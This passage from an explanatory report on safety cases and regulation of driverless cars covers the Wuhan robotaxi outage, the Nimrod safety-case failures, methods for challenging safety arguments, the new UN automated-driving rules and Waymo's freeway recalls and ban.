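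Each explanation implies a different failed assumption. If the connection failed, the safety argument had relied on an in-lane stop being acceptable anywhere and had not adequately covered many cars losing contact at once. If engineers sent the command, the weakness was that a few people could bring moving cars to a stop across the city with no check that each car was in a safe place. In either case, the cars themselves may have had no faults.

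Lu's car eventually reached the shoulder, so its engine, brakes and steering still worked. Bryant Walker Smith's standard expects a car to stop outside active lanes unless its condition or surroundings prevent it. By that standard, the original stop was probably a failure of the ADS. The car may have needed the restored connection before it could move, but under Smith's standard a level 4 system should not depend on that connection to leave a traffic lane.

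Three Chinese agencies quickly told cities with robotaxis to review the cars' safety and monitor it more closely, and regulators stopped issuing new permits, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The freeze kept companies from adding cars or opening in new cities. Regulators gradually resumed issuing permits after an industry-wide review ended in late June, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). A draft national standard, completed the same month, would require an ADS to control the car sensibly by itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails.

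Apollo Go returned to some of Wuhan's outer districts in August. A city official had promised in April to publish the findings, but by early September Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the repair addresses the fault.

### Why a hundred stops together are worse than a hundred apart

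Suppose each of 100 cars runs continuously and has a 10⁻⁴ chance per hour of losing its connection and stopping. Each will stop about once every 14 months. If the connections fail independently, two cars will stop in the same hour only about once every two years. If all the cars depend on one cloud service that fails at the same rate, all 100 will stop together about once every 14 months. The average number of stops per car is the same in both cases, so a safety case that gives only that average doesn't show whether the cars are likely to stop together.

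Cars that stop at the same time can block lanes for longer than cars that stop separately, because the number of recovery crews is limited. Suppose a company has ten crews, and each needs 20 minutes to reach and move a car. A car that stops alone blocks its lane for 20 minutes. If 100 cars stop at once, the crews clear them ten at a time, so the last car waits 200 minutes and the average wait is 110 minutes. Together, the 100 cars block lanes for 11,000 car-minutes, compared with 2,000 if they had stopped separately. If the risk of a rear-end collision is proportional to the time a car spends in the lane, the simultaneous stops are five and a half times as dangerous.

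Crews may be unable to reach a stopped car. In San Francisco, some robotaxis blocked others, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, so freeing one car could mean moving another first. A remote worker who deals with each car separately may not see which one to move first. The harm from an unnecessary fallback, h in the harm-rate formula, therefore has to rise with the number of cars that stop at the same time. An estimate of h based on isolated stops will be too low for a large outage.

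The three incidents involve three types of failure, which call for different tests before deployment.

| Failure | Where it occurred | Test that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | Cruise | Stage collisions with dummies under and beside the car, and check whether it stays still |
| Unsafe stopping place | Wuhan, and some San Francisco intersections | Cut the connection at many points in the ODD and record where the car stops |
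| Simultaneous demand | San Francisco and Wuhan | Simulate an outage across the whole fleet, with real remote staff answering |

Passing one of these tests is little evidence of passing the others. A car may detect a lost connection and stop smoothly, but in the middle lane of a ring road. Even if a car always reaches the shoulder, it may be one of hundreds of stopped cars whose passengers are calling the same ten people.

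### How to test the case for stopping

Operators argue that stopping a car under uncertainty often prevents something worse. After the Wuhan outage, an industry insider quoted in the Chinese press said that the cars had probably triggered a safety self-check and that stopping was a deliberate protective strategy. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of dead traffic lights, and says that most active trips finished before its cars parked or returned to depots. The Cruise crash also gives the argument some support, since it was the pull-over, not the emergency stop, that further harmed the woman.

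The argument depends on what would have happened if the cars had kept going, which injury counts don't show. By the zero-failure rule, a hundred stops in Wuhan without an injury are consistent with a chance of injury as high as 3 per cent per stop. The real upper limit is higher, because the stops happened in the same evening's traffic and were not independent.

Waymo could test its own case with the logs of its confirmation requests, which should show what the ADS proposed and what the remote worker decided. If workers approved 3,000 proposals in a row unchanged, Waymo could be 95 per cent confident that the check prevents a bad crossing less than once in 1,000 requests. It could then compare that benefit with the delays and blocked fire engines that the check caused. If workers often overruled the cars, waiting was justified, and the right remedy would be more staff or a better place to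 wait. Workers can also make mistakes, so engineers would need to replay a sample of the crossings in simulation to see which proposals would have led to a conflict.

Baidu and the authorities hold the records that would show whether the cars in Wuhan could still detect obstacles and steer after the fault. If the cars could, driving to the shoulder or the next exit was probably safer than stopping in the lane, and a replay with recorded traffic would give an estimate of how much safer. If the fault had disabled the driving software, an immediate stop may have been the best choice left, and the safety case would need to explain why one fault could disable the software in more than 100 cars.

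Koopman argues that after a poorly handled blackout, regulators should demand proof that operators can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power and the mobile network, damage roads and fill the emergency lines all at once. A convincing drill would combine several of these failures and measure how many cars stop in traffic lanes, how long they stay there and how long a fire crew waits for an answer.

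## How safety cases mislead, and how they are tested

A false assumption about a fallback can stay in a safety case if nobody runs a drill that would expose it. In the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, engineers had listed a fire hazard, but even that went uncorrected because the people who approved the analysis had not read it properly.

### The Nimrod safety case

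On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and exploded. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave examined the loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. Manufacturers had created the hazard in stages, fitting the duct in about 1969, connecting more equipment to it in about 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

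Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case lasted from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot-air duct, fell into both groups. According to the review, the company gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. The ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. The team later classed H73 as "Tolerable". Its leader, Baber, said afterwards that an explosion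 in that compartment had been graded "improbable" and should have been graded higher, Army Technology reported. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Under the zero-failure rule, even 300,000 flying hours without such a fire would have supported an upper limit no lower than 10⁻⁵ fires per hour. Hours flown in the first 20 years were also weak evidence, because the aircraft did not yet have the permanent refuelling equipment. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the RAF used its ageing Nimrods more heavily from the late 1990s. In November 2004 the duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which should have prompted someone to re-examine H73.

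The review concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. This judgement was made with hindsight, but it is plausible because the engineers had already listed the hazard and only had to finish analysing it.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants wrote long documents that gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and they described old aircraft as they were originally designed, ignoring wear. Few of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrods knew that a safety case existed. He still thought safety cases were invaluable, but wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" and have the armed services write them, with a major role for crews and mechanics.

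### Arguing for safety or looking for danger

Nancy Leveson, who ran the N-version programming experiment with John Knight, sees a deeper problem with approval by safety case. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (dated 2016 in MIT's online archive), she writes that an engineer who has to argue that a system is safe is prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing conclusion. Such an engineer may blame a failed test on the test itself but accept a successful one without question. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's findings.

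Leveson proposes instead that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. In her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, they take each control action and ask how harm could result if the system omits it, performs it when it shouldn't, times it badly or stops it too soon. To argue that a robotaxi's brakes are safe, a safety-case writer might cite 400 successful stops on a track. An engineer using Leveson's method would look for a sensor fault or software state that could make the car release its brakes while a pedestrian was still in front of it.

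She has also suggested that a regulator who reads an argument for safety adopts the mindset of the people who wrote it. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who check airliner designs for the American regulator don't suffer badly from the same bias. This is an expert's rhetorical question, with no data about those engineers, but it suggests that the problem is wider than safety cases, since anyone who judges a manufacturer's evidence could come to share the manufacturer's view.

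Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, reject some other criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They work at the University of York, where Kelly and colleagues developed Goal Structuring Notation, so they had little reason to concede the point.

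A regulator can answer much of Leveson's criticism by requiring the safety case to contain the search she wants, including the hazard analysis, the failed tests and the strongest arguments against the writers' own claims. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid also advised writers to argue that the risks are controlled, and to say where more work is needed, instead of arguing that the system is safe.

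The requirement alone would not have saved XV230, because its safety case was already supposed to identify, assess and reduce potentially catastrophic hazards. Engineers can treat the search for hazards as paperwork and do it carelessly, so someone else has to check what they looked for and how they dealt with what they found.

### Defeaters and eliminative argumentation

Engineers can add the doubts they find to the safety argument as defeaters. A defeater can contradict a claim ("the car hit a dummy last week"), cast doubt on evidence ("the distance sensor was out of calibration") or weaken an inference ("dummies on a track don't move like people"). In eliminative argumentation, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed, confidence grows as engineers find such reasons for doubt and eliminate them. More successful tests of the same kind add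 little confidence if they don't eliminate any of the remaining doubts.

Take the robotaxi company that claims its car will detect a pedestrian too late in at most 4 out of 100,000 encounters at night. Most of its evidence comes from simulation, and its ODD allows rain. A reviewer proposes the defeater that the simulator models rain wrongly, dimming the whole scene evenly and leaving out the glare of headlights on wet roads. If the reviewer is right, the simulated results may not apply to wet streets, even if they are reported accurately.

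A rough calculation shows whether the doubt matters. Suppose that a tenth of the encounters happen in rain, that the car only just meets its limit in dry weather, and that in rain it detects one pedestrian in 1,000 too late. The overall probability of late detection is

0.9 × 4 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.1 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁴

which is more than three times the limit. The company therefore uses the simulator to predict detection distances for 200 track runs in rain of varying strength, with oncoming headlights, and then carries out the runs.

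If every measured distance is within 2 metres of the prediction, the company can require the simulated car to detect pedestrians at 52 metres instead of 50. The new evidence removes the doubt for the rain intensities tested, provided the track produces the same glare as a street.

The predictions might instead hold in light rain but fail in heavy rain, where the car detects some dummies only 35 metres away. With the same reaction time and braking rate as before, the car can stop within 35 metres from about 33 mph, so the company could impose a limit of 30 mph in heavy rain. The revised safety case then needs a new claim that the car can recognise heavy rain and slow down before it encounters anyone.

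If the predictions are wrong by up to 20 metres in either direction and nobody can explain why, the doubt is unresolved. The company can exclude rain from the ODD, find evidence that doesn't depend on the simulator, or ask the person who approves the case to accept the doubt as a remaining risk. The unexplained errors are also a reason to trust the simulator less in dry weather.

Eliminating 14 out of 15 defeaters does not make a claim 93 per cent certain, because the remaining one may identify the failure that kills people. Writers can also fill the list with weak objections they know how to answer. Chen and colleagues count confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the problems that Assurance 2.0 has not solved. In the Nimrod case, H73 was in effect an unanswered defeater, and the project team disposed of it by choosing a category. This would be harder if closing a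 defeater required new evidence and the agreement of someone outside the project.

### Why one confidence score can hide a fault

A large safety case may contain thousands of claims and items of evidence, and an assessor would like a single figure for how far to trust it. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve methods of calculating one. In most of them, an analyst rates the individual items and a formula combines the ratings step by step into a score for the top-level claim. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found counterexamples to nine methods. The other three had no worked example they could reproduce or adapt.

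One of the nine rates, from 0 to 1, how sufficient the support for a claim is. Graydon and Holloway applied it to an argument that engineers have dealt with all 21 hazards of a system.

| Version of the argument | Calculated support for the safety claim |
|---|---|
| Reasonable evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.801 |
| Evidence for one hazard is strongly unfavourable | 0.765 |
| The same unfavourable evidence, with 19 other hazards merged into one | 0.079 |
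| Reasonable evidence for all 21 hazards, but an unfavourable operating history | 0.777 |

A claim that engineers have dealt with every hazard cannot be more probable than its least probable part. In the second version, the support for the claim about one hazard is only 0.05, so if an assessor reads the scores as probabilities, the total should be at most 0.05. The method lets favourable evidence about 20 hazards outweigh unfavourable evidence about one, and still rates the argument acceptable. An assessor who relied on such a score could easily overlook a hazard like H73.

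The third version describes the same system and evidence as the second. Only the way of counting hazards differs, yet the score falls to about a tenth.

Another method started from an assessor's confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered that confidence from 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the resulting confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0 per cent to 86.4 per cent.

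The SERENE project's method models how often a system fails separately from how severe its failures are. Graydon and Holloway compared two systems with the same four failure frequencies and the same four severities, paired differently. The worst failure had a frequency of 10⁻⁹ in the good system and 10⁻³ in the bad one. The bad system is about a million times as dangerous, measured by multiplying each frequency by its severity and adding the results, but the method modelled the two identically.

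The evidence for the methods was thin. One method's output was compared with the judgements of 31 Master's students. The two typically differed by between 0.66 and 1.10 steps on a five-point scale, about as much as the students' own answers varied when they judged the same argument twice. But the students' answers had also been used to set the method's parameters, and the students may have been wrong. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments of evidence more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. These were only opinions, since none of the experts had data on the method's accuracy.

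These counterexamples don't apply to conservative Bayesian inference, but the confidence it starts from usually comes from someone's judgement of an engineering argument.

### Whether safety cases work

It isn't clear whether safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues call the evidence base poor, and they found little serious research on whether the money and effort would do more good if spent on other safety work, such as detailed, prescriptive standards for each industry. The early British offshore evaluation doesn't settle the question either, because its figures came from the operators' own risk calculations.

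NASA commissioned two reports on assurance cases, which include safety cases but also cover other properties such as security. *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases. *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017) looked at whether they are effective and identified seven claims about them, for example that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and offer an efficient route to certification. Habli and colleagues point out that the 2017 results rest entirely on published literature, little of it systematic, and on what interviewees said about their own work. The claims are therefore expert opinion, and most are too broad to test directly.

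Some direct evidence of errors in finished safety cases comes from *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, in which Greenwell, Holloway and Knight studied three industrial cases. Two reviewers marked reasoning they believed to be faulty, then compared notes and agreed on a list. The researchers judged the frequency of fallacies significant and found common themes. The study shows that faulty reasoning can get into real safety cases and that trained readers can find some of it, though a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. Three cases are too few to estimate how common fallacies are in general, and the study did not measure how much the reviewers missed.

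Writing the argument in formal logic would let a computer check some of the reasoning, but *Formal Assurance Arguments*, a NASA paper, doubts whether this would improve the arguments or be worth the cost. A computer could confirm that "all hazards are controlled" follows from 21 premises without detecting that one of them is false.

Researchers are also testing large language models as reviewers. *CoDefeater* (2024) proposes using them to suggest defeaters, a task that otherwise depends on experts' experience and creativity. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested models as reviewers of assurance cases written in Goal Structuring Notation and concluded that people still need to refine the reviews. A suggested defeater does no harm if an engineer investigates it and finds nothing. A model's favourable verdict is riskier, especially if the same model helped to write the case and shares its mistakes.

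It is much easier to measure whether a review method finds more errors than whether it prevents accidents, because errors are common and experimenters can plant them. Suppose that reviewers normally find half of the planted flaws and that a list of defeaters raises this to 65 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, an experiment would need about 170 opportunities to find a flaw in each group. This would take roughly 17 reviewers per group, each looking for ten flaws, or somewhat more because results from the same reviewer tend to be correlated. Experimenters could test language models on the same documents. The result would give a regulator a reason to prefer one procedure over another, though it would not show how many accidents better review prevents.

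### What a reviewer needs

Until someone runs such experiments, the best guidance on review comes from investigations of reviews that failed. The Nimrod's safety case had a nominally independent adviser, QinetiQ, but QinetiQ never clarified its role, and the ministry never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. Reviewers need to belong to an organisation that doesn't lose money or status when a project is delayed, and they need enough expertise to form their own view. After the Nimrod review, the British government announced a separate military aviation authority, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009).

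Haddon-Cave proposed that the regulator own a single Risk Case for each type of aircraft, written by the regulator or the armed services. This would end the reliance on consultants, but a regulator that helps write a case is partly judging its own work. It seems safer for the operator to write the case and a separate body to decide whether to accept it.

Reviewers also have to see the underlying evidence. A former railway inspector told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. In the rain example, a summary could truthfully state that the simulator's average error was zero, although half of its predictions were 20 metres too long and half 20 metres too short. Only the results of the individual runs would reveal the problem. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction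 for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that government bodies or accredited third parties check whether the evidence is authentic and whether safety measures still work, but it does not show that this arrangement catches errors.

Finally, a reviewer must be able to withhold approval. Kelly calls a safety case an "apologetic safety case" when it explains away a known weakness because redesign would cost too much. A reviewer who can only comment has little influence once redesign is that expensive, and a regulator who sees the case only after production has begun will be under pressure to accept it. A project can still proceed after a refusal, as Sizewell B did with a weaker claim for its software.

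## Approval on a safety case and correction in service

Only a large fleet already in service could supply statistical proof that a driverless car rarely kills people, so the UN rules of 24 June 2026 require the manufacturer to give good reasons to expect a low risk before approval. After approval, the manufacturer must look for signs that those reasons were wrong and act on them. Meanwhile, a regulator can let the fleet grow in stages as failure-free driving adds to the initial confidence.

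UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 share a technical foundation but differ in legal force. Both rely more on the manufacturer's management, safety case and in-service reports than on tests with a fixed pass mark, as Japan's representative told the UN forum in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

### What the manufacturer has to provide

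A safety management system is the set of procedures by which a company designs, tests, releases and monitors its product. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the rules require a system that covers the whole life of the ADS, and audits of that system. The audits matter because much of a driverless car's safety case depends on how the company behaves. A good auditor might pick one near miss and trace it from the car's log to the engineer who analysed it and the resulting software change. An auditor who read only the procedures would repeat the mistake of the railway auditors who followed paper trails.

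The safety case must show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Neither requirement has a numerical threshold. According to GlobalAutoRegs, proposed guidance would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the comparison with a human driver. Two companies could then choose different human drivers as their benchmark, and the authority would have to judge both choices.

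Tests take place in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an American law firm's analysis of the draft GTR, says that authorities would assess whether the test environments are suitable and could ask for demonstrations or further tests. No finite set of tests can establish that a system meets the draft's requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Testing is more useful when an authority picks the weakest claim in the safety case, such as a claim about simulated rain, and asks for track runs that could refute it.

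Every vehicle also has to record safety-relevant data. The draft required the recordings to be protected against manipulation and readable in standard formats. After the Cruise crash, some regulators at first heard only that the car had stopped, and a standard record would have let them check that account. Finally, manufacturers have to monitor their cars in service and report what the rules call critical and significant occurrences, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains.

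In September 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no instructions for assessing them, and assessment instructions that match no requirement. Until the drafters fix these mismatches, two authorities could approve the same car after checking different things.

### Type approval and self-certification

Under type approval, a government authority examines a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the safety standards, and the government can investigate afterwards and press for a recall.

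Regulation No. 185 is written for type approval. It comes under a 1958 UN agreement whose members include the EU countries, Japan and South Korea, and it will bind the countries that apply it. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the text on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It could therefore enter into force about the end of January 2027 at the earliest, although UN News reported in June that this would take roughly a month. Inside Global Tech (*UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026) expects the EU to add the regulation to its own approval system soon after adoption, and Japan and South Korea to follow.

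Countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals, so a weak review in one country could allow poorly vetted cars onto the roads of many others. When Switzerland asked whether a provision on the powers of approval authorities also covered authorities that receive an approval from abroad, the British representative answered that it covered only those that grant one.

GTR No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. The June vote established the regulation, which has no direct effect on manufacturers. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, each member is expected to begin incorporating some or all of the regulation into national law, and to explain in writing if it finds it cannot. China said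 in January that its national regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions.

Sidley expects that the United States, although it voted for the GTR, will almost certainly not copy it into its own law. American vehicle standards have to be specific and objective, and a safety case requires judgement. In March 2026 NHTSA began work on performance requirements for ADSs, which it expects to lead to at least one federal standard (*AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance*, 2026). It is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and work zones, and plans to take comments until July 2027. For now, a manufacturer whose driverless car meets the ordinary vehicle standards can certify it without submitting a safety case to the federal government. States can still require a permit to operate it, as California does.

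A car without a steering wheel or pedals may not meet some ordinary standards, in which case its manufacturer needs an exemption. NHTSA used to fix the conditions of an exemption for the life of the vehicles. It now issues an operational authorisation that it can change later, so a company can start with a few slow vehicles in one district and ask to expand as the system improves. This is close to staged approval, but it applies only to exempted vehicles.

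NHTSA also requires companies to report crashes. From mid-June to the end of 2025, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving ADSs and 787 involving driver-assistance systems. By July 2026, its exchanges with companies under the revised reporting order had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. But crash reports can miss a serious fault that hasn't yet caused a crash, as when a car drives through a closed work zone and hits nothing.

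### Measuring whether an assumption still holds

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for the safety of autonomous products, addresses this problem with safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the company has evidence that the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

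Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars will injure a road worker no more than once in 100 million freeway miles. The figures here are invented. The cars meet a closed work zone once in 500 miles, and the company assumes that one in 50 incursions injures someone. If p is the chance that a car enters a closure it meets, then

(1/500) × p × (1/50) ≤ 10⁻⁸, so p ≤ 2.5 × 10⁻⁴

The safety case therefore depends on the assumption that cars enter at most one in every 4,000 closures they meet. A fleet that drives 500,000 freeway miles a week meets 1,000 closures, so at exactly that limit it would have one incursion every four weeks on average. The company decides how it will respond to incursions before the service opens.

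| Incursions in four weeks | Chance if the fleet is exactly at the limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 63 per cent | Engineers review each incursion |
| 2 or more | 26 per cent | Cars avoid roads with scheduled closures |
| 4 or more | 2 per cent | All cars leave the freeways until the company has revised the case |

If the true rate were ten times the limit, the fleet would reach four incursions in about 11 days on average. The first injury would come after about 20 weeks. A lower threshold for leaving the freeways would catch smaller problems, but would also interrupt the service unnecessarily more often. Even with a threshold of four, a fleet exactly at the limit would have roughly a one in five chance of being withdrawn each year.

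Counting the incursions is the hard part, because a car that doesn't recognise a closure will not log that it entered one. The company has to compare its cars' tracks with the road agency's closure schedule and add reports from police, road crews and passengers. It also needs to check the assumption that one incursion in 50 injures someone, perhaps by measuring how fast the cars were going and how close they came to workers.

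General measures of near misses are less specific. The European Commission tested some on American driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, as GlobalAutoRegs reports. The best one, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With a measure this accurate, a threshold that catches 80 per cent of crashes might also flag 20 per cent of normal driving. If one stretch in 100,000 ended in a crash, only about one flag in 25,000 would be followed by a crash. Such a measure is more useful for seeing whether a fleet is getting worse than for predicting a particular crash.

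### Whether an unsafe stop has to be reported

The occurrences reportable under the UN rules include an ADS's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. In an April 2026 proposal for the guidance, SAE argued that this leaves out cars that stop in unsafe places and cars that get into a conflict with other traffic on the way to a stop. In July, the drafters dropped the provisions on the stopping place but added a different example, an ADS that does not move to a safe state in the way its safety case describes.

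Under that wording, an unsafe stopping place does not by itself make a stop reportable, but it can if the company promised a better one in its safety case. In the earlier fleet, 50 of 1,000 fallbacks ended in a traffic lane although the shoulder was free. A company that had promised to use a free shoulder would have to report all 50, while one that had promised only a controlled stop might have to report none. The first company would look worse because it had promised more. An authority can prevent this by refusing any safety case that does not specify where the car will stop after each kind of fault on each kind of road.

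A pattern of bad stops might be reportable under a separate category, as a performance issue that presents an unreasonable risk. SAE wants that category to apply only if an analysis of frequency and severity shows such a risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs, another proposal would delete the guidance's references to reduced safety margins and to exceeding limits on exposure to hazards. SPIs are supposed to detect such changes, so the deletion could make it easier for a manufacturer to avoid reporting a crossed threshold.

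None of this is final, because the UN forum received the guidance only in November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and has not yet voted on it. The drafters are continuing their work on stopping places in a second phase, with draft amendments due by January 2029.

### Waymo's recalls and freeway pauses

Waymo's recalls and service pause show how correction in service works. An American recall obliges a manufacturer to fix a safety defect, and for a robotaxi the fix is often a software update. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles after some passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In May 2026 it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were driving into flooded streets. A recall over standing water covered more than 3,000 vehicles,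 according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

Waymo's trouble with work zones lasted longer. In April and May, its cars in Arizona and California failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up among construction signs and lights, with police in the distance. Waymo stopped freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami in May, and in June recalled nearly 3,900 cars. In its recall report, the company described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Freeway rides resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

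On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, for both testing and rides. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo said the encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions.

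Part of the process worked. Waymo withdrew from freeways in May without waiting for an injury, and in November the DMV acted within six days. Waymo's return to freeways in July was the weak point. The DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action.

The June fix may still have helped. If the dozen or so incursions in the recall report happened over about two months, an ineffective update would have been followed by about two dozen more between July and early November, at the same freeway mileage. The DMV's statement describes only one closure that Waymo cars entered in that period. A proper comparison needs complete counts of the incursions and of the closures the cars encountered, and the public statements give neither. Even a large improvement could leave the rate too high.

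Three cars with the same software at one closure also look like a small-scale common-cause failure. An operator can limit the damage if it learns of the first incursion in time to reroute the cars behind.

To lift the ban, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Showing this through road driving alone would be slow. In the invented example, the cars would have to encounter 12,000 closures without entering any to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they enter no more than one in 4,000. The full fleet would need 12 weeks to do this, and a test fleet with a tenth of the mileage would need more than two years. Waymo could save much of that time by staging closures on a track and replaying recorded ones in simulation, with extra tests of the layouts its cars mishandled before.

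The company also has to know why the cars went wrong. Japan told the UN working group in October that this is difficult for end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Engineers may be unable to reproduce a fault or find its cause. A regulator then has little reason to believe that an update has removed the fault rather than just changed the conditions in which it appears.

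### Restricting the ODD as a fallback for the fleet

When Waymo stopped using freeways, it narrowed its operational design domain (ODD). Narrowing the domain works like a fallback for the whole fleet. Incident reports and safety performance indicators (SPIs) serve as the monitor, the company or the regulator triggers the change, and the fleet then keeps to roads where the evidence for its safety is stronger.

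Such a restriction can avoid some of the hazards of one car's fallback. The operator stops planning freeway routes, and cars already on a freeway can leave at the next exit, so none has to stop in a fast lane. In the San Francisco blackout, by contrast, cars had already stopped at intersections when Waymo suspended service.

The terms of the harm-rate formula still apply. If the company learned of the incursions late, the monitor missed several early warnings. The restriction can also cause harm, because trips that avoid the freeway take longer and pass more pedestrians and junctions, and some passengers will switch to cars with human drivers. It also leaves the original fault in place, so a car that cannot recognize a closure may still enter a work zone on a city street, though usually at a lower speed.

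How narrow the restriction should be depends on what engineers know about the fault. If cars failed only at night-time ramp closures, avoiding those ramps might be enough. Waymo's cars had failed in two states, and again after a fix, which makes a ban on all freeways easier to justify. Floods need another kind of restriction, because conditions on a street can move outside the ODD within minutes. The operator has to stop service early based on forecasts, or show that each car can recognise deep water.

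The DMV could act quickly because Waymo needs its permit. A bill before Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, aims to replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework, according to Sidley. If the bill took this permitting power away from the states, federal regulators would need an equally quick way to take a fleet off some roads while leaving it on others.

### Who bears the risk in the meantime

Robotaxi passengers choose to ride, but the road crew near Burlingame had no say in whether Waymo's cars drove past them. Critics object that the company gains experience and revenue while other people carry part of the risk. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, said in CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) that self-driving cars should be held to a higher standard before they come into widespread use. Todd Spencer, who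 leads an association of American truck drivers, accuses the industry of fighting "even minimal transparency and accountability", according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). His members have a stake in the matter because driverless trucks would compete with them.

Land Line also counts 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California in 2026, as of 19 November, and Waymo cars were in 536 of them. It is hard to judge safety from these counts without the mileage. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo cars tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, but the Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and concluded that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling.

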